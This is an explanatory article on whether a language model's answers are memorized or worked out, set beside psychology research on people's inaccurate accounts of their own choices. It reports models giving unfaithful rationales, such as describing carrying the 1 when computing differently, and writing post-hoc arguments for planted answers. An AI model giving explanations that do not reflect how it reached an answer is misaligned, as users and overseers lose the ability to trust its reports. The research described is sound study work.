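# Telling retrieved answers from reasoned answers when a language model explains itself

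## What is the difference between a retrieved answer and a reasoned answer?

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can usually give reasons for its answers. These reasons often look sound, but they do not establish how the model produced the answer. It may have worked the answer out from the question, or the same question and answer may have appeared in its training data and the model reproduced the answer from memory. In the second case, the reasons played no part. Researchers have several methods for telling these cases apart. Psychologists faced much the same problem earlier with people, who sometimes give sincere but false accounts of their own choices.

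### How a language model produces text

A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. The program converts the text so far into numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which does arithmetic on the previous layer's output. The network then outputs a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Each run is called a forward pass.

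A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. They hold whatever the model retains from its training data. Its activations are the temporary numbers that each layer produces during a forward pass, and they differ from text to text. Models learn their strategies for answering questions during training, rather than having them written by programmers. Even the developers do not understand most of these strategies, according to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) by Anthropic, which makes Claude. Facts and skills share the same weights, and nothing in the output shows whether a token was recalled or calculated.

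A chain of thought is the series of steps a model writes before its final answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, give the example of finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. A model typically writes out the Pythagorean theorem, calculates the third side as 13 cm and adds the three sides to get 30 cm. The practice became popular around 2022. Ge and Liao (2026), in *Can a Neural Network Think Before It Speaks?*, recall that asking a model to write its steps could raise its accuracy in mathematics from around 20% to over 80%.

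The gain has a mechanical cause. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of operations in sequence. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that some problems need more steps than that, or a number of steps that depends on the results of earlier ones. Once the model writes down an intermediate result, that result becomes part of the text, and the next forward pass can start from it. A written step can therefore help produce the answer, but this doesn't show that it did so in a given case.

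### Where the answer came from, and whether the reasons are true

A retrieved answer is one that a model recalls from its weights, using a stored link between the question and the answer, without working it out from the question's content. Retrieval here does not mean fetching a document or using a search engine. A reasoned answer is one that the model works out from the question's content, so it would change if the relevant content changed.

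Nwadike and colleagues draw the lines differently. They limit "memorization" to near word-for-word reproduction, and "reasoning" to a search in which each step depends on the last and the model has to decide when to stop. Between the two they put "comprehension", which covers answers by association. For example, if a question says that Sammy wants to go where the people are, a model can pick "populated areas" from a list of options because the words go together. The definitions above are broader. A stored link counts as retrieval even if it survives a rewording of the question, and *The Illusion of Reasoning* (Lan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that stored links can. A short calculation counts as reasoning even if it involves no search. The Sammy question is a borderline case under these definitions, because the model need not have stored the answer but does hardly any working out to reach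 it.

A rationale is the text that a model or a person offers as the reasons for an answer. Its faithfulness is the degree to which it describes the process that produced the answer. Barez and colleagues break this down into four conditions:

- Each step is causally relevant, so that replacing it with its negation, say, would alter the answer.
- The answer depends on the steps, and not on something else such as a hint in the prompt.
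- The account is complete, in that it leaves out no factor that mattered.
- The reasoning is sound by the standards of its field.

Soundness is an odd requirement to include with the others, because a model can reason badly, and a faithful account of bad reasoning would contain the mistake. Barez and colleagues acknowledge this. Dependence matters most for telling retrieved answers from reasoned ones, because a model could recall the 30 cm from memory and still write out a correct application of Pythagoras' theorem.

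Whether an answer was retrieved or reasoned is a separate question from whether its rationale is faithful, and all four combinations occur. Researchers at Anthropic traced the activity inside Claude and found reasoned answers with both faithful and unfaithful rationales. On a problem that required the square root of 0.64, the rationale was faithful, because the intermediate step of taking the square root of 64 appeared in the activations as well as in the written steps. To add 36 and 59, Claude ran two calculations in parallel, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit, and combined them into 95. When the researchers asked how it had reached 95, it gave an unfaithful rationale, describing the schoolbook method of carrying the 1.

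Retrieved answers can also come with faithful or unfaithful explanations. One exam question that Nwadike and colleagues discuss asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. Nobody could derive the answer, "appeal to ignorance", from the question without having met the term. If a model answered correctly and added that this is simply the standard name, the answer would be retrieved and the rationale faithful. The problem arises when a model retrieves an answer but gives reasons that played no part in producing it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) deliberately created such cases in *Reasoning or Retrieval?* by training models to associate particular questions with wrong answers. Some of the models then wrote a chain of thought with arguments leading to the planted answer. This is a post-hoc rationale, an explanation made to fit an answer the model already had.

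Some answers are neither retrieved nor reasoned. When asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes described a calculation, but Anthropic's researchers found no trace of it inside the model. The answer was apparently a guess. A model may also copy an answer from a hint in the prompt and then write steps that lead up to it.

### One answer by three routes

A grade-school problem that Lan and colleagues use as a case study illustrates the difficulty. Jack has a stack of 6 books that is 12 inches thick, and 80 pages make an inch. How many pages does each book have on average? The stack has 12 × 80 = 960 pages, so each book averages 960 / 6 = 160 pages.

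A model can arrive at 160 in at least three ways. The question may have been in its training data, and the model may have stored a link from it to 160. The 12, the 80 and the 6 then help it recognise the question, but it never multiplies or divides them. Or the model may do the arithmetic in its layers before it writes anything. Or it may write "12 × 80 = 960", take the 960 back in as part of the text, and divide it by 6.

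The printed rationale can be identical in all three cases. A model that has memorized 160 can still write the multiplication and division first, because its training rewarded answers of that form, and the steps will be correct because the problem is easy. The model may also have memorized the steps, if its training data contained a worked solution. Retrieval and reasoning can also both contribute to an answer. Wang and colleagues tampered with the stored answers and the written steps separately, and found that either could change a model's final answer. The 160 may therefore depend on both, in which case it is useful to ask how reliably the model would have reached it with only one of them.

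### Why an early answer need not be a remembered one

A model that still produces 160 when prevented from writing any steps may have remembered the answer. But as Lan and colleagues make clear, it may also have calculated the answer without visible steps, so this test cannot establish recall. *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Fu and colleagues (2025), calls such calculation implicit reasoning. A plainer name is silent computation. Both memory and silent computation can produce a pre-committed answer, which is one the model has fixed internally before its chain of thought begins. Silent computation is the hardest confound in this subject because from outside it looks just like recall.

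Language models can do a good deal of computation without writing out steps, so an immediate answer may be either reasoned or retrieved. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats to improve (no-CoT) math performance*, Greenblatt (2025) generated arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations each and made models reply with only a number. Claude Opus 4.5 got about 46% right. The expressions were new, so stored answers cannot explain the score. On well-known competition problems, again without written steps, the same model scored 80 to 90%, and its accuracy was unrelated to the problems' difficulty. If it had been working out the answers, it would have missed more of the hard problems. Greenblatt took this as strong evidence of contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data. The model therefore gave both reasoned and retrieved correct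 answers immediately, and only the pattern across many problems distinguished them.

An instant answer is even weaker evidence of memory in newer models. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* (2026) reports results for two OpenAI models on GSM1k, a set of grade-school word problems much like the one about Jack's books. Without written steps, GPT-5.5 solved 84% of them and GPT-6 Astra 97%, and both scored 100% on a separate arithmetic test. GSM1k dates from 2024, so either model may have seen some of its problems in training. Even with a generous allowance for that, such a model can probably do a two-step sum easily without writing out the steps, so an instant 160 is next to no evidence that it remembered the answer.

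Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, made up questions so that the model was less likely to have seen them before. One asks for the surname of the most famous physicist whose first name begins with the same three letters as the grain in sake. Astra answered immediately and correctly in all 20 trials, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in all 20. Another group of questions asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the surname of an inventor who has a capital city's airport named after him. Astra was always right when the question named the city, Belgrade. Accuracy fell to 70% when Astra had to identify the city from its position on the Danube, and to 20% when it also had to identify the river from Einstein's birthplace. This decline is easier to explain if Astra was calculating the answers with limited room than if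 it was retrieving them, because such a calculation would fail more often as the chain grows.

A small or absent gain from written steps is also hard to interpret. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), written steps added between 0 and 4.6 percentage points on MMLU and ARC, two collections of multiple-choice exam questions. On ARC, the models already scored 82 to 95% without them. The questions may need little step-by-step work, the answer options may give clues, or the models may have seen the questions before. The paper treats these explanations as complementary, which seems right, so a small gain is not evidence of memory in particular.

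### Answers that mix recall and calculation

Many answers combine retrieval and reasoning. A model may recall how to solve problems about stacks of books (multiply thickness by pages per inch, then divide by the number of books) and apply the method to Jack's numbers. It may also recall that 12 × 80 = 960 and calculate only the division. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by lookup, combining addition with something like a stored table of results for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60.

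The mixture is clearer in questions that require combining facts. When Claude was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Anthropic's researchers found that it first activated the fact that Dallas is in Texas and then the fact that the capital of Texas is Austin. It recalled both facts but worked out the answer from them, rather than retrieving a stored answer to the whole question. When the researchers replaced the internal representation of Texas with that of California, the answer changed to Sacramento.

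Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, tested whether models can combine facts without writing out the steps. The questions used less familiar combinations, such as the element whose atomic number is the age at which Tesla died, for which the model has to recall 86, then radon. With no written steps, but with meaningless filler numbers after the question, Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions right. The older GPT-4 got under 10% of two-step questions right. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) did more to rule out stored answers by training models on invented facts. Without written steps, the models could not combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. This ability therefore seems to depend on how the model learned the facts, and failure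 with one kind of fact does not rule out success with another.

By the definitions above, these successes are reasoned answers. An answer is retrieved when it comes from a stored link between the whole question and its answer, so a reasoned answer can still use recalled facts and methods. The distinction becomes less clear as a model sees more problems of the same type. Nwadike and colleagues compare a model that has seen three such problems with one that has seen ten thousand. The first may have to reason through the next problem, while the second may rely on something like muscle memory. A practical test is to change the numbers, for instance by making Jack's stack thicker, and check whether the answer changes accordingly.

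### Reasons before the answer and reasons afterwards

A model writes its chain of thought before the answer and uses it as input when producing the answer, so the steps can affect the result. An explanation requested afterwards cannot have affected the answer, and can at best accurately report how the model reached it. Anthropic suggests that the model's explanation about carrying the 1 was inaccurate because the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, but had to learn its own methods for doing arithmetic.

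Reasoning written before the answer may not have produced it either, since the model may have already settled on the answer. Sometimes the text shows this. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which a model gives the third side of a triangle as 16, later uses the correct value of 13 without comment, and gets the perimeter right. Following the written steps would have given a different perimeter. More often, the text contains no such slip.

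Users may also see only a summary of the model's chain of thought. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* (2026) reports that this is true of several recent Claude models and all the GPT and Gemini models it tested. A summary can leave out a step that mattered, so it is a second possible source of error in the account.

### Why the difference matters

If a model retrieved 160, its success is no evidence that it can solve the next problem, with a different stack of books. Test scores that rest on retrieved answers overstate what a model can do with new questions, and you can't tell from the score alone how many answers were retrieved. Wang and colleagues argue that when developers train a model by rewarding correct final answers, a retrieved answer earns the same reward as a reasoned one, so the model can improve its score without getting better at reasoning.

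Trust in explanations is a separate concern, even when the answer is right. Barez and colleagues used a language model to sort 1,000 recent papers involving chains of thought, and estimated that 21.7% made a central claim that depends on the written steps accurately describing the model's computation. Of the 35 medical AI papers, 14 did so. A medical model might recommend a treatment because of an accidental correlation in its training data, but give a plausible clinical argument for it. A doctor could check that argument line by line and find nothing wrong.

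## How accurately do people explain their own answers?

People can also give convincing reasons that had nothing to do with what they chose. Psychologists have mostly studied this with preferences and opinions, which have no correct answer to remember or work out. Their experiments are still relevant to language models because, in both cases, researchers can judge an explanation only if they know the real cause from another source.

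### The stockings experiment

The best-known experiment comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) by Nisbett and Wilson. The two psychologists set up what looked like a consumer survey and asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position might have had an effect, virtually everyone denied it. Nisbett and Wilson found the position effect by accident, after failing to influence people with the smell of the garments.

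In another study, they had 81 students memorize pairs of words, including "ocean-moon", and later asked them to name a detergent, expecting the pair to bring the brand Tide to mind. Across eight such cues, memorizing the pairs doubled the rate of the expected answers, from 10% to 20%. When the students explained their answers, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it. They almost never mentioned the word pairs, although nearly all of them could still recall nearly all the pairs. When the researchers asked specifically about the pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably had an effect.

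People also made the opposite mistake of crediting influences that had no effect. In a third study, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the scene, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the scene's impact.

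### Reasons inferred from common beliefs

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people infer the causes of their choices rather than observe them. Someone explaining why they enjoyed a party considers why people generally enjoy parties, and answers that they liked the people there. They may check that their worst enemies were not among the guests, but they do not examine what produced the enjoyment. Their answer comes from beliefs about causes that they share with the people around them, so it is correct when the real cause is one that people commonly recognize. For example, people recognize a stocking's knit as a reason for preferring it, but not its place on a table. Anthropic similarly suggested that Claude described carrying the 1 because that is how people usually explain a sum.

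If this theory is right, an outsider should be able to guess people's explanations without having had the experience. Nisbett and Bellows tested this. Women read a long file on an applicant for a counselling job, in which the researchers varied five facts, such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she was, and then said how each fact had influenced each judgment. Other women, who never saw the file, guessed how such facts would influence their own judgments.

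For intelligence, the readers' reports correlated at 0.94 with the facts' actual effects, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The outsiders' guesses did just as well, at 0.98. For the other three judgments, the readers' correlations were between −0.31 and 0.14, and the outsiders again did about equally well. The readers seemed to gain nothing from having made the judgments themselves. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that a correct explanation is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. By this standard, a stockbroker who correctly says how much weight they give to a company's earnings may only be repeating what they learned in training.

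Recalling a fact is different, because people often have no reasons to offer. Someone who has just given their mother's maiden name usually cannot say how they came up with it, except that it came to them. An acquaintance of Nisbett and Wilson's said that he had first thought of his uncle's last name, which was the same, but that does not explain how he recalled his uncle's name. He had reported an intermediate result, perhaps quite accurately, and mistaken it for the process. A written step in a chain of thought can mislead in the same way.

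### Objections to Nisbett and Wilson

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged several weaknesses in their studies. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Position may also have been only one of several causes, so they could have been right that something else mattered more. And the studies could not show that people can never observe their own thinking, only that they did not do so well enough to answer such questions correctly.

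Position may also have been the wrong thing to ask about. Nisbett and Wilson guessed that shoppers pass over the garments they see first in favour of later ones. If so, a shopper who found no difference between the pairs may have chosen the last one examined, and position mattered only because it determined which pair came last. Denying an effect of position would then be a smaller error than it looks. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, concluded that the study fails at least one of their criteria for research of this kind. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argued that people who cite the stocking study as evidence against introspection are mistaken about what introspection is supposed to be about.

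In 1978, Smith and Miller made the more basic objection that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report, which makes the claim hard to test. They also objected to the statistics in several of the studies. When they reanalysed the data from the job applicant study, they found clear evidence that the readers did have access to their own thinking. This matters because the comparison with outsiders is the best support for the theory, and the stockings study is not enough on its own. Smith and Miller recommended asking when people have such access, rather than whether they do.

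The psychologists Ericsson and Simon argued that people report reliably on what passes through their attention if they say it aloud while they work. Reports are less reliable when people have to reconstruct their thoughts later or explain influences they never attended to. The stockings question required shoppers to do both, even though the interviewers asked it straight after the choice. Thinking aloud is the closest human equivalent of a chain of thought, and the question to the shoppers resembles asking a model to explain itself afterwards. The comparison is loose because Ericsson and Simon's argument depends on how human attention and short-term memory work.

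### Swapping the chosen face

Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) wrote in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness research, yet no experimental programme was continuing its work. They had developed choice blindness experiments to fill this gap. In choice blindness, people fail to notice that someone has swapped their choice, and often defend the choice they didn't make.

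*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) reports the original experiment, which used a card trick. The experimenter held up photographs of two women's faces, and the participant pointed to the more attractive one. On swap trials, each photograph had a copy of the other face hidden behind it. The experimenter laid the photographs face down and slid the hidden card across the table, covering the original with a sleeve. About two seconds after last seeing the faces, the participant picked up the card, which showed the face they had rejected. The experimenter then asked why they had chosen it.

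The researchers excluded two of the 120 participants for seeing through the trick. Each of the remaining 118 judged 15 pairs and gave reasons for six of their choices. The experimenter swapped three of these six, which produced 354 swapped trials.

Johansson and colleagues counted a swap as noticed at once if the participant gave any sign that something was wrong. At the end they also asked increasingly pointed questions, and then revealed the trick. Participants who said they had noticed something could pick out the swapped photographs. A correct pick counted as a detection even if the person also picked unswapped photographs. This was generous, but under a stricter rule that ended the interview after the question about whether anything seemed odd, the interview would have added only one detection.

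A participant who catches one swap is likely to watch for the next, so the researchers also calculated the rates without the trials that followed each participant's first detection. *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues, 2013) gives the corrected figures.

| Criterion | All swapped trials | Without trials after a first detection |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed at once | 13% | 8.2% |
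| Noticed at once or identified afterwards | 26% | 20.4% |

People noticed swaps between dissimilar faces no more often than swaps between similar ones. They noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but even then, they immediately noticed at most 27% of swaps between dissimilar faces. Participants who had noticed nothing also heard the experiment described as if it were hypothetical, and 84% of them said they would have spotted the swaps.

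Johansson and colleagues were sure that most people would have caught the swaps immediately if told to look for them. The low detection rates therefore measure how often unsuspecting people notice a swap, rather than the most they could notice.

### Reasons for real and swapped choices

The researchers next compared the reasons people gave for swapped and unswapped choices. Raters who did not know which reasons followed a swap found no difference in how emotional, specific or certain the reasons were. The two sets also did not differ in length, amount of laughter, use of past or present tense, or how often people could give no reason. People commented on their own choice more often after a swap, typically by questioning their motives, but only in 5% of cases.

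Some people explained their choice by naming a feature that only the swapped-in face had, so that feature could not have been a reason for the original choice. Others gave a reason that fitted only the face they had really chosen, such as her smile, when the photograph in their hand showed a solemn woman. Their explanations drew on some memory of the real choice, even though they had accepted the wrong card. Many other explanations would have fitted either face because they named features that both had, such as a nose.

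### Defending the opposite moral opinion

Researchers have found choice blindness with faces, the taste of jam and the smell of tea, and a 2026 study extended the work to human annotators and language models. The most striking human case may be moral opinion, since we expect people to know their own moral views.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, gave 160 people in a park a survey. About half rated their agreement with general moral principles and the rest with statements about current issues, on a scale from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). One statement was that governments should be forbidden to monitor email and internet traffic on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. The statements were on a lightly glued slip of paper, which came off when the participant turned the page over the back of the clipboard. This revealed a version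 in which some statements had the opposite meaning, so that "forbidden" was now "permitted", but the ratings were unchanged. Participants then read aloud and explained three of their answers, two of which were now the reverse of what they had said.

Participants corrected 41% of the reversals immediately. When asked afterwards, they said they had noticed others, which brought the total to just under half. 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once, as judged by three raters who did not know the participants' original answers.

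Indifference alone does not explain why participants accepted the reversals, which had moved their answers by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. Participants corrected reversals of strong opinions more often than reversals of mild ones, but they still accepted nearly a third of the reversals of answers at the ends of the scale. The experimenter may have encouraged some of this by summing up each reversed answer ("so you do agree that...?") before asking for reasons. Correcting a stranger also takes some confidence, although the researchers tried to make it easy. Most people who did so assumed that they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale.

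### Whether people noticed after all

Some people may register a swap without reporting it. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues looked for signs of this in an online survey before Argentina's 2015 presidential election (*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, 2017). Participants rated 12 political statements and then saw four of their answers again. For most participants, the program had moved two of the four to the other side of the scale. Participants said how confident they were in each answer and whether they would like to change it. The researchers counted an alteration as detected if the participant wanted to change the altered answer, and by this measure people missed 55% of the alterations.

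Even when people left altered answers alone, they were less confident in them. Their confidence averaged 74.2 out of 100, compared with 80.4 for unaltered answers with a similar level of agreement. Among the 816 people who left both altered answers alone, 60% were less confident in each of those than in either of the two unaltered ones. Only about one in six would show this pattern by chance.

Rieznik and colleagues call this unconscious detection, but the data do not show that it was unconscious. Some people may have felt that an answer looked wrong and not bothered to change it. It seems clear that many people who let an alteration stand did not treat the answer exactly like their own. Johansson and colleagues found no such drop in certainty with the faces, but they had raters judge certainty from short spoken remarks, which is much less sensitive than asking thousands of people to rate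 their own certainty with a number.

Petitmengin and colleagues tried to help people notice the swaps. They repeated the face experiment with 30 participants and three swaps each. After two of the swaps, they asked for reasons in the usual way. After the other, they left the card face down and interviewed the participant for 17 to 45 minutes before the participant saw it. The interviewer had the participant recall the moment of choosing and describe which face they looked at first, what they looked at next, and what came just before they pointed, but never asked why they had chosen the face. Participants detected 80% of swaps after such an interview, compared with 33% without it.

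The gap is large, but the study was small and the interviewer knew which photographs had been swapped. The researchers checked the transcripts for hints about the faces, but a transcript would not show a change in tone or expression. The interview also gave participants a long time to rehearse their memory of the chosen face before they saw the wrong one. The result is good evidence that people remember more about a choice than they say when quickly asked why, but weaker evidence that they can observe their reasons. Participants could catch the swap just by remembering which face they chose, even if they were quite wrong about what attracted them to it.

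### What a defended swap establishes

The swap experiments by Johansson and colleagues show that people can invent reasons for a choice they never made, but not that they form their reasons for real choices in the same way. Johansson and colleagues raised a more radical reading of their results. If people explain choices they did not make in much the same way as choices they did make, then perhaps invention is normal and truthful explanation needs to be demonstrated.

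The radical reading has some merit. A person who has not noticed a swap has no cue to answer differently from usual. If they look at the card in their hand and name something attractive about the face, they probably do the same on ordinary trials. Their explanation is then right only when that feature was what attracted them before. This seems quite plausible for the photographs, where the card was in full view and explanations averaged fewer than 40 characters.

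But similar explanations can have different origins, just as a model can print the same working for Jack's books whether it calculated 160 or remembered it. Explanations that short also leave little room for differences to show. And the missed swaps probably over-represent choices for which people had few reasons, because people with firm reasons are more likely to notice a swap, and their trials then drop out of the comparison. In the moral survey, people with stronger opinions caught more reversals. In Argentina, government supporters were hardest to fool about social programmes and the distribution of wealth, and opposition supporters about corruption, the issues central to each side's case.

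### When people do know how they chose

A better way to learn about real choices is to study them without a swap. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films. A table described each option by nine features, such as a home's size and the traffic nearby. Afterwards, participants reported how much each feature had mattered to them. The researchers also estimated this by finding the weights that best predicted each person's choices.

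The reported and estimated weights matched well. Their average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Many participants had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but excluding them only lowered the averages to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. When 147 decision scientists predicted the result for homes, their average guess was only 0.44. Participants were less accurate about how they had combined the features, such as whether they had weighed several or just used one. Between 35% and 47% identified their method fully, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

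Morris and colleagues also applied Nisbett and Wilson's standard. They showed each participant's choices to an outsider and paid the outsider for accuracy. The participants were still more accurate, with average correlations 0.17 higher for homes and 0.25 higher for films. The outsiders could also draw on common beliefs about what matters in a home and make inferences from the choices, so neither explains the participants' advantage. The advantage is what one would expect if participants observed their own thinking, but it does not prove that they did, because they may have had other private knowledge, such as memories of earlier choices.

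These results can mostly be reconciled with the stocking experiment. In the home study, the features were listed in a table, participants knew from the start to pay attention to how they chose, and every feature was a sensible reason to prefer a home. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be accurate when the real influences are noticeable and plausible. Their theory has more trouble explaining why participants were more accurate than outsiders. Morris and colleagues caution that people may be less accurate about choices in ordinary life, where nobody sets out the options in a table.

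### How the experimenters knew the real cause

Nisbett and Wilson knew the cause in the word-pair study because they had controlled it. Students who had memorized "ocean-moon" said "Tide" more often than students who had not, and the pair accounts for the difference. But the difference doesn't show why any particular student said "Tide", because some would have said it anyway and nobody can tell which ones. The stocking study has the same limitation, because a quarter of shoppers would have picked the rightmost pair by chance, and those shoppers were right to say that position had not influenced them.

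Swapping the faces after a participant chooses lets the experimenter judge a single explanation, because a reason that fits only the face the participant didn't choose must be false. The swap doesn't reveal the true reason, though, and without a swap the experimenter can't detect an invented reason this way. Morris and colleagues could estimate what mattered to each person, but only across 100 choices, and the estimates were only as good as their mathematical model of how people choose.

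Researchers can get closer to the cause of a single answer with a language model than with a person, because they can plant the answer in the model's weights, as Wang and colleagues did, and compare its behaviour before and after. They can't use any of the designs above to tell whether a person remembered a particular correct answer or worked it out. For simple sums, psychologists can at least compare what people say they did with how long they took.

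## How can a remembered answer be told from a calculated one in people?

An adult asked to add 6 and 7 answers almost at once, and may have remembered 13 or worked it out quickly, for example as 6 + 6 + 1. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tried to find out which. They time the answers, study the mistakes, and ask people after each problem how they solved it.

### Response times and mistakes

A child who solves 5 + 3 by starting at 5 and counting "six, seven, eight" takes three steps, and 5 + 4 takes one more, so response time should rise steadily with the smaller number. Groen and Parkman found this pattern in first graders, whose times rose by about 410 milliseconds per unit, according to *Finger Tracking Reveals the Covert Stages of Mental Arithmetic*. In adults the rise was only 20 milliseconds per unit, which seemed too fast for counting, so Groen and Parkman concluded that adults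 recall the sums. Psychologists call the rise in times and errors with larger numbers the problem-size effect.

A mixture of strategies could produce the same average, though. If adults recalled 19 of every 20 sums and counted out the other at a first grader's pace, their average time would also rise by about 20 milliseconds per unit. Adults do seem to mix strategies. Canadian university students solve up to 40% of basic additions by some procedure, such as 5 + 1 + 1 + 1 for 5 + 3, according to *Strategy Use and Basic Arithmetic Cognition in Adults* (Metcalfe, 2010).

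People take longer over 9 × 8 than over 2 × 3, but this problem-size effect doesn't prove that they calculated. *The neural bases of the multiplication problem-size effect across countries* points out that they could be recalling the answer slowly. Children may practise larger products less at school, and may come to associate 8 × 6 with neighbouring answers in the multiplication table, such as 56, as well as with 48. Someone who answers 56 may therefore have recalled the wrong entry, but they may also have added up eights and included one too many.

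Researchers still disagree about whether adults remember or calculate the answers to the smallest sums. Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020), in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory or automated counting*, argue that adults count when both numbers are between 1 and 4, but so fast that they are unaware of it. In the data they cite, response times rise with problem size for these problems, but not for other problems with sums from 7 to 10. If interference between memories caused the rise, times should rise for those other problems too. Their critics, Chen and Campbell, set aside sums of 9 and 10 as unusually easy to remember. Thevenot and Barrouillet reply that the times don't rise even when the sums of 10 are excluded.

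Most researchers still think adults recall these sums, and most children over ten say they do. But *Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development* found that as children get older, part of the brain responds more strongly to changes in the size of very small sums, and took this as evidence of automated counting. If that is right, people who sincerely say they recall the answer to 2 + 3 are mistaken. *A Computational Model of Basic Addition Solving* (2026) combines the two views, proposing that counting and recall develop together and that the solver selects between them.

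### How practice turns calculation into recall

Adults learned their sums long ago, so researchers can't watch them change from counting to recall. Logan (1988), in *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, therefore gave people a kind of arithmetic they had never practised. Participants judged whether equations such as A + 2 = C were true, which this one is because C is two letters after A. People typically start by counting through the alphabet, and each letter counted adds 400 to 500 milliseconds to their response time. Each participant saw 80 equations, 72 times each, over 12 sessions.

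According to Logan's instance theory, people store a separate memory, called an instance, each time they solve a problem. When the problem comes up again, the stored instances race against each other and against the calculation, and the first to finish supplies the answer. Practice doesn't make the calculation faster, but it adds instances. Because retrieval times vary by chance, the more instances there are, the faster the quickest one is likely to be. In Logan's simulations, the calculation still won 21% of races after 16 presentations and 16% after 32.

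The theory predicts that the average response time RT will follow a power function:

RT = a + bN^(−c)

N is the number of times the person has practised the problem, a is the fastest time they can reach, b is the time that practice can save, and c is the rate of learning. The early trials save the most time. The theory also predicts that the spread of the times shrinks with the same exponent c, which Logan said no other theory of skill learning predicted.

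The times for adding 2, 3 and 4 fitted these curves reasonably well. In Logan's fitted curves for true equations, adding 5 took over two seconds longer than adding 2 on the first presentation and about 0.3 seconds longer on the last, so the extra time per count, which was the sign of counting, had almost disappeared.

The curve fitted the +5 equations less well. After about 24 presentations, people began to improve faster than it predicted. Many participants attributed this to switching strategy, and several said they had deliberately memorized the +5 equations because these were the hardest. Logan did the same when trying out the task, remembering G + 5 = L as "Gordon Logan". The sudden change in response times is evidence that the participants' reports were true.

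Rickard challenged the instance theory in 1997 with two experiments on similar made-up arithmetic. People had switched entirely to memory by about the 60th exposure to each problem. Their response times followed one power function while they calculated and another while they recalled, but no single function fitted both periods. Logan and Rickard agreed that practice mostly helps with the particular items practised. This gives another test of recall, because someone who has learned a method should also do better on new problems.

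### A false sense of knowing the answer

People can judge whether they remember an answer before they produce it. Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, studied how they do this with two-digit problems such as 23 × 27. Participants had 850 milliseconds to choose to retrieve the answer or calculate it. If they chose to retrieve, they had another 1.4 seconds to start answering, and if they chose to calculate, they had 20 seconds. Correct retrievals within the time limit earned far more than correct calculations.

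*To Calculate or Not to Calculate* (Schunn, Reder and colleagues, 1997) explains that Reder and Ritter's first experiment was flawed because many participants chose "retrieve" for every addition problem and then quickly worked out the answer. For the second experiment, Reder and Ritter replaced addition with an invented operation called "sharp", which takes longer to calculate. To work out 24 # 16, you add the tens digits (2 + 1 = 3), add the units digits (4 + 6 = 10), then multiply the two sums together and by 3, which gives 90. Participants gave only the last two digits of longer answers.

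Reder and Ritter had participants practise 18 problems over 200 trials and choose whether to retrieve or calculate the answers. Participants learned some of the answers, and their choices were quite accurate, in that they could usually retrieve an answer when they chose to and usually could not when they chose to calculate. But some problems paired practised numbers with a different operation, so someone who had often seen 24 × 16 might now see 24 # 16. Participants did not know the answers to these problems, yet they chose "retrieve" as often as for the practised ones. They seem to have judged by how familiar the numbers were.

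They might instead have begun to recall the answer to 24 × 16 and mistaken it for the answer to 24 # 16. Schunn and colleagues tested this by showing some problems repeatedly but asking for an answer on only about two of every seven showings. On the others, the screen went blank as soon as the participant had chosen whether to retrieve or calculate the answer. Participants knew the answers to these rarely answered problems about 10% of the time, compared with 26% for the other problems. But they chose "retrieve" equally often for both kinds once the researchers allowed for the time spent on each problem. This is good evidence that the question alone can make people feel they know the answer.

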